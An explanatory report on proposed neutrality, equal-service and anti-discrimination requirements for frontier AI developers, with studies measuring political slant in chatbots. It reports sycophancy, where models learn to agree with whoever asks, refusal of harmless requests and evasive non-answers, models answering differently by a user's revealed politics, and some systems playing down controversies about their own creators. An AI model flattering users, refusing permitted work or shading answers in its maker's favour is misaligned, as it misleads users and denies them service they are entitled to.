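# Neutrality and equal-service requirements for frontier AI developers

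## What does it mean to require an AI developer to be neutral?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell or offer access to them. Their products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are AI models that generate text after training on very large collections of writing. Hundreds of millions of people ask these products questions, some about politics, and many businesses build their own products on the same models. Since 2025, officials and scholars, mostly in the United States, have proposed that the law require frontier developers to be neutral.

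People who call for neutrality have meant different things by it. Some want a model's answers to favour no political viewpoint. Others want a developer to serve similar users and customers on the same terms, whatever the model says. Anti-discrimination law adds a requirement that a system's outcomes should not leave people of one race or sex worse off than others. A developer can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two. Knowing where people make decisions in building a model helps explain how.

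### Where choices enter a model

A model first learns, during pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text that someone has to assemble. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources include pages that OpenAI's web crawler collected, the public web archive Common Crawl, material from partners, conversations from users of products such as ChatGPT (subject to their privacy settings), and text that earlier OpenAI models generated. OpenAI filtered this text "for quality and safety", but the summary does not define quality.

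Frontier developers do not publish their training text, but a few smaller models have open collections that outsiders can inspect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the collections behind three such model families and used two language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents leaned either way. Among these, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. The classifier probably did not create this gap, since in validation it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text also correlated strongly (0.88) with those of the finished models. This suggests that the text influenced the models' stances, but a correlation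 over eight issues cannot establish that it did.

A model that has only been pre-trained is not much use. If asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with another question, about the capital of Germany. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives this example and explains how developers turn such a model into a working assistant through post-training. In this later stage of training, people's choices and ratings shape how the model answers, refuses and presents itself. The developer first shows the model prompts paired with good responses, and a few thousand pairs are enough to teach it that a question calls for an answer. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes four to nine answers to the same prompt, people rank them from best to worst, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict the rankings. The developer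 then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly with the reward model.

The people who rank answers follow written guidance, much of which consists of judgement calls about which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and when to push back on a user. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes its own as a "constitution". The process also has effects that nobody wrote into the guidance. For example, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

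The term "steering", which recurs in the legal disputes, means deliberately shaping a model's answers towards an objective, by training or by instruction. Post-training involves a great deal of steering. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), told the US government that no developer can complete post-training without making choices. It is a further question whether a model steered this much could still count as neutral.

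After training, a developer can still quickly change a model's answers without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and users often cannot see it. In the safety report on its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models, Anthropic described some worse responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its chat site, and left retraining for later releases. A developer could add or remove an instruction about abortion or immigration just as quickly.

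Filters outside the model can also affect what users receive. A classifier can block a request before the model sees it, and another filter can alter an answer before it reaches the user. A refusal may therefore come from a filter, the system prompt or training. A softer kind of refusal is to respond without answering the question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this avoidance, and gives the example of a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and is told only that schools teach children between 5 and 18. When a model refuses harmless requests, developers call it over-refusal.

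The remaining choices are commercial. A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model, and the developer can close an account for breaking it regardless of how the model responded. Developers also set the terms of access. Members of the public usually use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, with the developer's system prompt and filters in place. Businesses can instead pay to use the API, which lets them build the model into their own products. They typically write their own system prompts, so the same model can sound quite different on a bank's help page and in the developer's own app. A developer can also offer the same model on different terms. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to everyone. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity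 and biology.

Developers disclose only part of this. Timoneda points out that an outsider who sees a slanted answer usually cannot tell which step produced it.

### Three demands under one word

The most familiar meaning of neutrality is political. Fisher and colleagues define it as "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", and a neutrality requirement here means a rule that holds a model's answers to that standard. Even-handedness is a weaker standard, which requires a model to give opposed political requests help of the same quality, whatever its own leanings. A model that sounds left-wing when a user asks for its opinion could still be even-handed if it wrote equally good speeches for both parties. Applying either standard can lead to false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. For example, a model that gave vaccine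 safety and a vaccine hoax the same weight would treat both camps alike but misinform the reader.

An equal-service requirement obliges a developer to offer access on the same terms to users or customers in similar positions. English courts have imposed this kind of duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. It later applied to railways and telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes extending the idea to companies that sell models through an API. Its rule would forbid unreasonable discrimination between similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality of service. A developer could still sell cheaper and more expensive tiers and refuse to serve fraudsters. The rule would not cover political content, so a company could comply while selling a fiercely partisan model to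 everybody at the same price.

The demand about outcomes comes from civil rights law, in which a rule has a disparate impact if it leads to worse outcomes for a protected group without mentioning that group. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of facial recognition. Early systems learned mostly from pictures of white men, so they were worse at recognising women and people with darker skin, though no engineer had written a rule about race or sex. A chatbot that gives poorer answers to questions in nonstandard English would have a similar fault.

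### The leaflet

Suppose a town is about to vote on capping rents. A tenants' group supports the cap and a landlords' group opposes it. Each asks the same chatbot for a one-page leaflet.

Both groups pay the same subscription and wait the same few seconds. The tenants get a crisp page with a good slogan. The landlords get three hedged paragraphs and a suggestion that they consider the needs of low-income renters. In price, speed and access the developer has treated the two customers identically, but its answers favour one side of the vote. (One could reply that the writing is part of the service, in which case the developer has failed on equal service too. The two ideas do blur at this point.)

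Now suppose the developer fixes the writing, so that both sides get leaflets of the same quality. Each group then applies for API access to build a leaflet tool for its local branches. The developer accepts the tenants but turns down the landlords, because the landlords' software supplier competes with the developer's own products. The model's answers are now even-handed, but the developer still serves the two groups unequally, for a commercial reason unrelated to rent.

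Suppose finally that both groups get the API on the same terms. Each asks the model to pick the 2,000 households most worth sending a leaflet, and the model ranks households by how often their members have voted. Black residents in this town have voted less often than white residents, so few of them hear from either campaign. The developer has treated both customers equally and given neither side of the debate an advantage, but the ranking still leaves Black residents worse off, even though it never mentions race. Existing statutes may or may not cover such a case. If the developer instructs the model to correct for the disparity, it is steering the model, and a critic may call the instruction ideological.

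An AI system's response can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, in which the users differed only in the political identity they revealed through small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that mirrored each user's view, while Google's Gemma never took one. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Groups in the town might therefore get different responses to the same request, depending on what they had revealed earlier in the chat. A developer that allowed this would be giving similar users different service because of their politics, which violates two of the demands.

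### Intent and results

Any of these demands can be written as a rule about the developer's intent or a rule about the model's output. The landlords' leaflet may have been weak because the training text contained fewer good arguments against rent caps, which nobody at the company chose. The developer would then comply with a rule against deliberate slant but break a rule against slanted answers. Conversely, if an employee writes "favour tenants" into the system prompt, but the model largely ignores the line and both leaflets come out fine, the developer would break only a rule about intent.

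An investigator has to look for proof of intent in system prompts, instructions to raters and internal messages, but for proof of results in tests of the answers. Neither kind of proof is easy to get. Fisher and colleagues observe that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent, and that the consequences of an action are uncertain.

Actual proposals differ on whether neutrality depends on a developer's intent or on a model's results. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), uses both. It provides that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them, which is a rule about intent. It also provides that models "shall be truthful" when users seek facts, which, as worded, is a rule about results. The draft policy of the Federal Trade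 Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, also focuses on intent. According to ZwillGen, the FTC would ask whether a company deliberately designed its system to produce a worse output in the service of some other objective, and would excuse hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as technological limitations. Disparate impact, by contrast, depends on who ends up worse off, regardless of intent.

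### Who has to comply, and under what law

A government can require neutrality of every developer, or it can make neutrality a condition of its own purchases. President Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, takes the second approach. Under the order, the federal government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work, but it must avoid buying models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer that dislikes a purchasing condition can give up the contract, which may be expensive but leaves its other products alone, whereas a general duty forces it to comply or leave the market. General duties therefore raise the sharpest concerns about compelled speech, which is expression that the government forces a private speaker to make or carry. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the government may generally choose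 what speech it adopts through procurement, but they object to applying the same standards to the private market.

Officials and reformers have tried four legal routes so far:

- Procurement: the July 2025 order tells federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- Consumer protection: the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal on which public comment closed on July 31, 2026, would apply the federal ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems and secretly steer them towards ideological ends.
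- Anti-discrimination law: the state of Colorado passed an Artificial Intelligence Act directed at discrimination by AI systems, and the FTC (2026) argues in its draft policy that federal law overrides such a statute wherever the two conflict.
- Competition law: Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to require equal treatment of API customers, and name FTC rulemaking and antitrust lawsuits as alternatives, though this route has so far produced only proposals.

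## Can a model trained on human judgements be neutral?

A law that requires neutral answers assumes that a model can give them. Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can. Their argument is good, but political philosophers use "neutral" in several senses, and the argument does not show that neutrality is impossible in every one.

### Why neutrality looks impossible

Post-training works by preferring some answers to others, and a reward model would have nothing to learn from raters who had no preferences. Even if a developer recruited raters from every part of society so that no faction dominated, the model would still be likely to reproduce the norms and biases of that society at the time. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make this point in their joint comment to the FTC of July 2026, quoting the researchers David Rozado and Philip Tetlock.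 For example, a perfectly representative panel in 1955 would have produced a model that was moderate by the standards of 1955.

The three groups argue that a developer cannot make a model neutral by undoing its changes, because there is no neutral baseline to return to. An AI system that diagnoses disease can be accurate in a plain sense, because people have labelled the cases and each one has a right answer. Accuracy is harder to define for a system that judges job applications, and the groups call the idea incoherent for a language model as a whole. Single statements may be true or false, but in the strictest technical sense the model itself is "accurate" when it matches the distribution of its training text. A model that is accurate in this sense will repeat a myth if its training text repeats the myth more often than it corrects it. Returning to the pre-trained model would therefore only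 restore the slant of its documents.

The missing baseline is a serious problem for anyone who wants to restore a model to some original, honest state, which is why the three groups cite it against the FTC's draft policy. It matters less for narrower complaints. If an employee adds "favour tenants" to a system prompt, the obvious baseline is the same model without that line.

The remaining option is to say nothing, but Fisher and colleagues argue that this implicitly favours the stronger side. In an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, which Iwasa (2010) discusses in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, two children each ask their father to back them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. Likewise, a chatbot that won't discuss the rent cap leaves voters to hear mostly from whichever campaign can afford more advertising. Taking a middle position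 isn't neutral either, since moderate views are also political. A cap on half the town's flats, for example, would have its own supporters and opponents.

Phillips-Brown (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic neutrality* without relying on human bias. On this account, a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no part in how it delivers results. A search engine aims at relevance, but relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a child searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how storms form and discusses the obscure Hurricane Hortense, while another is short and covers the famous Katrina. Neither is more relevant overall, so something other than relevance has to determine which comes first. A chatbot faces the same problem when ordering arguments about rent caps.

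Choosing at random doesn't make a choice neutral in every respect. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that has room for one interview, with two Democratic candidates and four Republicans to choose from. If it draws a candidate at random, there is a two in three chance that it interviews a Republican. If it first draws a party and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat is twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. So the newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both.

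### Which kinds of neutrality survive

The political philosopher John Rawls faced a related question about the state, which has to govern citizens with conflicting ideas of a good life. As Dai and Xiao (2025) recount in *Embracing Contradiction*, he distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to minimal ones such as impartiality and consistency. Neutrality of aim means that the state does nothing intended to favour one outlook over another. Neutrality of effect means that the state does nothing that makes people more likely to adopt one outlook, unless it also compensates for the influence. Of the three, Rawls kept only neutrality of aim. He thought neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which outlooks people adopt, and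 he did not claim neutrality of procedure for his own theory of justice, which rests on substantive values.

The impossibility argument is strongest against two kinds of neutrality that Rawls had already given up, neutrality of procedure and neutrality of effect. Post-training cannot be neutral in procedure, because a rater cannot use consistency alone to decide which of two answers about abortion is better. It cannot be neutral in effect either, because any useful answer will influence somebody. It's doubtful that anyone should want neutrality of effect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that never changed a user's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to change it. Most philosophers who defend state neutrality also set neutrality of effect aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to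 Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

A model trained on human judgements can still be neutral in aim, because nothing about such training forces a company to try to help one party. Executive Order 14319 relies on this sense of neutrality in its rule about intent. Phillips-Brown considers neutrality a false ideal but accepts that a system can be "locally" neutral, meaning that values of one particular kind, such as political values or the operator's financial interests, play no part in its results. When a search engine ranks two equally relevant pages, some outside value has to break the tie, but the company can avoid letting its own interests push a less relevant page above a more relevant one. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for doing that with its shopping service. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tests AI models for a local neutrality of this kind and finds that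 some systems play down controversies about their own creators.

Neutrality of aim is a weak standard. Phillips-Brown imagines a small, little-known party and a search engine that gives extra weight to well-known subjects. The party's pages rank lower even though nobody meant to hurt it, and it can fairly complain that another weighting would have been just as reasonable. (A party whose pages are less relevant on every weighting has no such complaint.) The political theorist Alan Patten makes a different objection in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He supposes that legislators establish a state church only because they expect it to make the government more respected, with no view on whether its teachings are true. The policy plainly favours one religion even though their aim does not. Similarly, a developer that softened its model's criticism of the governing party only to stay out of trouble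 would meet the standard of neutral aim.

Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, under which the state gives rival outlooks equivalent help or hindrance, whatever its motives or the eventual effects. For a chatbot, this is close to even-handedness. Patten also offers a reply to Fisher and colleagues' point that neutrality cannot be neutral because it already affirms values such as tolerance. On Patten's view, neutrality is "downstream" of other values, which provide the reasons for adopting it. A country that stays neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship is still neutral, even though its motive is partial. On this view, however, neutrality is only one consideration among several and can give way when something more important is at stake.

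Equal help is hard to judge because it depends on the baseline against which help and hindrance are measured. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that to be neutral is to help or hinder the parties to an equal degree, and to do so for that reason. His example, which Iwasa quotes, is a war between Somalia and Ethiopia in which Uruguay had no dealings with either. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering, Uruguay has to start supplying one side to be neutral, which most people would call taking sides. Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the warring countries' reasonable expectations provide the baseline, but Iwasa objects that expectations can vary even in the same circumstances. Sadurski's reply looks stronger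 for chatbots than for wars, because two campaigns that pay for the same product and ask for the same leaflet can both expect the same effort.

Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build their practical proposals on that remark. Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings are partly compatible. People who agree on a baseline can say that one answer is closer to neutral than another, but Raz doubted whether they have good reason to agree on any particular baseline. So a developer that claims to be nearly neutral should have to state its baseline.

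Iwasa adds an arithmetical argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state can make the distances nearly equal only by supplying an absurd amount, such as 1,000 units. A chatbot's refusal is similar, because it treats all three citizens nearly equally but gives none of them what they want. But a chatbot can also set out all three positions side by side on one page, an option this state lacks.

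Research on algorithmic fairness gives some further reason to take approximations seriously. Dai and Xiao cite proofs that, outside special cases, no predictor can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once. But when researchers studying 18 real datasets allowed a small disparity instead of none, they found plenty of models that came close on all three. Dai and Xiao conclude that developers should likewise keep conflicting measures of neutrality and track them all, since each reflects something that some people mean by the word.

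### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency apply to a single answer. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to how one system behaves across many users and questions. Neutrality through diversity applies to the whole market. Suppose a voter in the town with the rent ballot asks, "Should I vote for the cap?"

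| Approximation | What the voter might get | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the chatbot won't discuss the vote | The voter learns nothing and may be annoyed |
| Avoidance | A definition of a rent cap, or the current average rent | The answer may confuse, and the chosen fact may hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments for and against | The answer is long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
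| Output transparency | Advice to vote yes, with a label saying that it leans left | The advice can still sway a voter who has read the label |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whether the voter is a tenant or a landlord | The answer ignores the voter's situation, and may be equally slanted for everyone |
| Reflective neutrality | "Yes" for a voter on the left, "no" for one on the right | Voters hear their own opinions back |
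| System transparency | An ordinary answer, from a developer that publishes its model's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots with different leanings | The voter has to compare contradictory answers and know which way each chatbot leans |

The researchers judged each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get. None passes on both safety and agency. If those judgements are right, a developer has to choose between shielding users from slanted material and letting them decide for themselves.

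Some of the techniques are also incompatible, since a model cannot both give everyone the same answer and mirror each user's politics. The mirroring on abortion that Timoneda found in GPT would count as reflective neutrality, although it is hard to distinguish from sycophancy. A technique that is neutral in one answer may also favour one side across many. For example, a chatbot treats both campaigns alike if it refuses every request about the rent cap, but not if it refuses only the landlords' requests.

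Fisher and colleagues then tested which techniques existing models used in their answers. Dai and Xiao report that the test covered nine models and 7,314 political queries, though the full results list ten models. These include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newer models have long since overtaken all three. The queries covered voting procedures, human rights, contested policies, conspiracy theories and harmful requests. For each kind of query, the researchers decided in advance which response they wanted, such as a direct answer on how to vote and several viewpoints on policy.

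GPT-4o came closest to what the researchers wanted. It answered 89% of the voting questions directly, gave several viewpoints on 99% of the policy questions and refused every harmful request. R1 took a side without acknowledging it on 21% of the policy questions, and refused only 17% of the harmful requests. The results on human rights are more worrying for anyone who wants models to give several viewpoints by default. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude gave several viewpoints on 69% of them and R1 on 77%.

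These figures are rough. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time overall but only half the time on human rights. The study covered 17 conspiracy theories, and the percentages for them look like fractions of 17, so the 12% of good-faith questions that Claude avoided is probably two cases. The researchers also chose the "right" response to each kind of query, and they describe that choice as subjective.

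### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues offer the most developed recent defence of neutrality as a workable aim. Drawing on research on mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust in a shared source of information. They want enough widely used AI models to be neutral, but not every model.

To define neutrality, the researchers give each possible response to a question two approval scores, one from people on each side of the issue. They discard any response if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining responses form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral response is the one on it with the smallest gap between the two scores. The researchers call this the point of "maximum equal approval". Without the discarding step, a blunt refusal that displeased both sides equally could count as neutral even when a better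 answer would please them both. This definition needs no unaltered model for comparison, but it rests on the value judgement that the two sides' approval should count equally, which the researchers openly defend as a matter of fairness.

To test this, the researchers took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts and collected 1,600 responses from five AI models. Some responses were the models' ordinary answers. For others, the researchers told GPT-5.4 either to argue for one side or to write a short paragraph for each side and end by acknowledging the trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans rated the responses without knowing which model had written them.

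On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 out of 1 with both sides. The two-paragraph answers averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. People preferred answers that simply agreed with them, but the difference was small, as those answers scored about 0.75. A company could therefore offer balanced answers without losing many partisan customers, if approval in a survey predicts what people use. On abortion, however, balancing the answer reduced conservatives' approval by 26%, which the researchers attributed to people objecting that the other side appeared at all.

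Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the inequality, as in Montefiore's example of the weaker child. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group's approval the same weight as a large one's, which already helps many of the less powerful. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often dispute which side is more powerful. They concede that equal weight may sometimes be wrong. A stronger objection is that people may approve of a false answer.

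### False balance

Stray and colleagues asked about questions of value, such as carbon taxes, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, because equal treatment can mislead people about facts. Two people can agree on everything known about carbon taxes and still disagree about them, because one cares more about energy bills and the other about future generations. A chatbot can help both equally without hiding the truth from either. But if it gives equal space to both sides on whether the climate is changing, readers may think the evidence is equal too. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of the available information may differ between political camps, in which case a model could only look balanced by using worse sources for one of them.

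One alternative is to give views space in proportion to their standing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares xAI's AI-written encyclopedia with the volunteer-written one, defines a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", separates facts from opinions, and neither exaggerates fringe views nor states seriously contested claims as fact.

Most political questions mix fact and value. Economists can study whether a rent cap reduces the building of new flats, but whether a town should accept fewer new flats so that existing tenants can stay is a question of values. A good answer would report the evidence on building accurately, even if it weakened one side's case, and present both sides' values fairly.

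Someone still has to decide which claims are settled. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing a response, in which one branch depends on whether the facts are "contested or debated". They admit that a question such as whether human activity causes climate change is hard to classify. If "contested" means that many people disagree, a well-funded campaign can make a settled fact contested. Using disagreement among experts instead requires someone to choose the experts.

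Stray and colleagues would decide whose views to include by their share of the population. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up a quarter of the population should find its view represented. That is a sensible rule for values, but it would also include a falsehood if enough people believed it. They expect their approval test to reduce this problem, because people on each side will give low ratings to misleading arguments from the other, though they say this still needs testing. They also suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. They may be right, but some sources have much better records of accuracy than others.

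Wikipedia's editors decide which positions are too fringe to include. A developer has to make that decision for any question a user might think of, mostly through training and its guidance to raters. Some of these decisions may happen without anyone writing a rule. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used language models to judge whether articles were neutral. When the researchers deleted their definition of neutrality from the instructions and repeated part of the test, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The models had apparently learned much the same idea of neutrality in training.

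## How is political slant in AI models measured, and how much is there?

Researchers measure political slant in four main ways. They give a model questionnaires, ask it to give opposing political sides the same help, have people of different parties rate its answers, or examine its responses to realistic requests. Most American studies have found that models lean left. In 2026, most models stayed near the political centre in ordinary writing tasks, but some took sides very firmly when a prompt forced them to choose. Each method measures something different, so no single figure can describe a model's overall slant.

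### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model the kind of political quiz that people take online. The researcher asks whether it agrees, for example, that the government should cap rents, and makes it choose an answer ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each answer carries points, and the total places the model on a left-right scale. The score shows how closely the model's answers match those that the quiz writer considers left-wing or right-wing.

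Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined political quizzes with three other measures: whether a model's wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which policies it recommended, and how warmly it wrote about public figures on each side. Together, the four measures showed that most systems leaned left. Rozado added the other measures because a quiz may be badly calibrated and because people don't normally make chatbots choose from a list.

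A quiz total also means little if the answers are unstable. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) finds that models differ substantially in how reliably they answer. It also distinguishes a bias on particular policies from a political worldview, which requires consistent stances across many policies. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. When a model refuses some questions, its total covers only the ones it answered.

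Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a forced-choice test from October 2026 by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the American midterm elections, and added: "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't just guessing the winner.

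Those percentages leave out refusals. Each model gave 1,437 answers, three for each of 479 races, and the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counted 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok in Convovo's data. Convovo also ran a version with web search switched off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. Grok then refused all three attempts in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because both conditions changed at once, the test can't separate their effects. Search is a plausible cause, since Grok's searches in the first test returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

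The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that a test through the API does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is a good reply to the claim that ChatGPT tells people to vote Democratic, but a company that built a voting guide on the API could get the same answers Convovo did.

### Paired prompts

Paired prompts directly test whether a model helps both political sides equally. The researcher writes two requests that differ only in their politics, such as one for a leaflet supporting a rent cap and one for a leaflet opposing it, and gives them to the model in separate conversations. A grader compares the two answers. The score is the share of pairs in which both sides got comparable help, so a model with strong opinions can still score 100%.

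Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a large test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The nine types of task included persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal.

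The conditions somewhat favoured Claude. It ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. (Gemini came first anyway.)

Anthropic had also used its own model as the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The landlords' three hedged paragraphs would be one such answer. Llama 4's score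 therefore depends a good deal on whether answers like this count as helpful.

Anthropic ran the same test on a newer model, Mythos 5.1, in September 2026. Without a system prompt, it scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

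Scores this close to the maximum can hardly distinguish one good model from another, and they cover only the faults the grader looks for. For example, two essays can be equally long and well sourced even if only one sounds enthusiastic, so it helps to score tone separately. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses one paired-prompt measure for sentiment and another for helpfulness.

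### Ratings by people of both parties

A third method measures perceived slant by asking members of the public to judge models' answers. Researchers put political questions to several models and show people two answers to the same question, without the models' names. The raters judge which way the answers lean, and the researchers compare the judgements of Democrats and Republicans.

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by collecting 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans of answers by 24 models on 30 topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Raters saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, they perceived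 nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

The strongest part of this evidence is that many Democrats, as well as Republicans, saw a left-wing slant, which makes the finding hard to attribute to partisan suspicion. A simple instruction to be neutral made the models express more ambivalence, reduced the slant raters saw, and modestly increased Republicans' interest in using them.

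Perceived slant can still mislead in both directions. An accurate answer may look slanted to people who believe something false. The researchers limited this problem by choosing topics that mostly depend on values. A slanted answer may also look fair if it leaves out an argument the rater has never heard.

### Realistic requests

The fourth method uses real user questions, or prompts written to resemble them, and checks the answers against a list of faults or against the positions of real political parties. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a list of faults. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged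 conservative question says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't securing the border.

GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

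These numbers are useful for comparing models but hard to interpret alone. A score of 0.1 doesn't mean a tenth of the answers are biased, and even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and code, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also left out web search, which may have mattered a lot in Convovo's test.

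Before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology took the other approach. They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish issues (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). They classified the roughly 148,000 resulting texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party, and most were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

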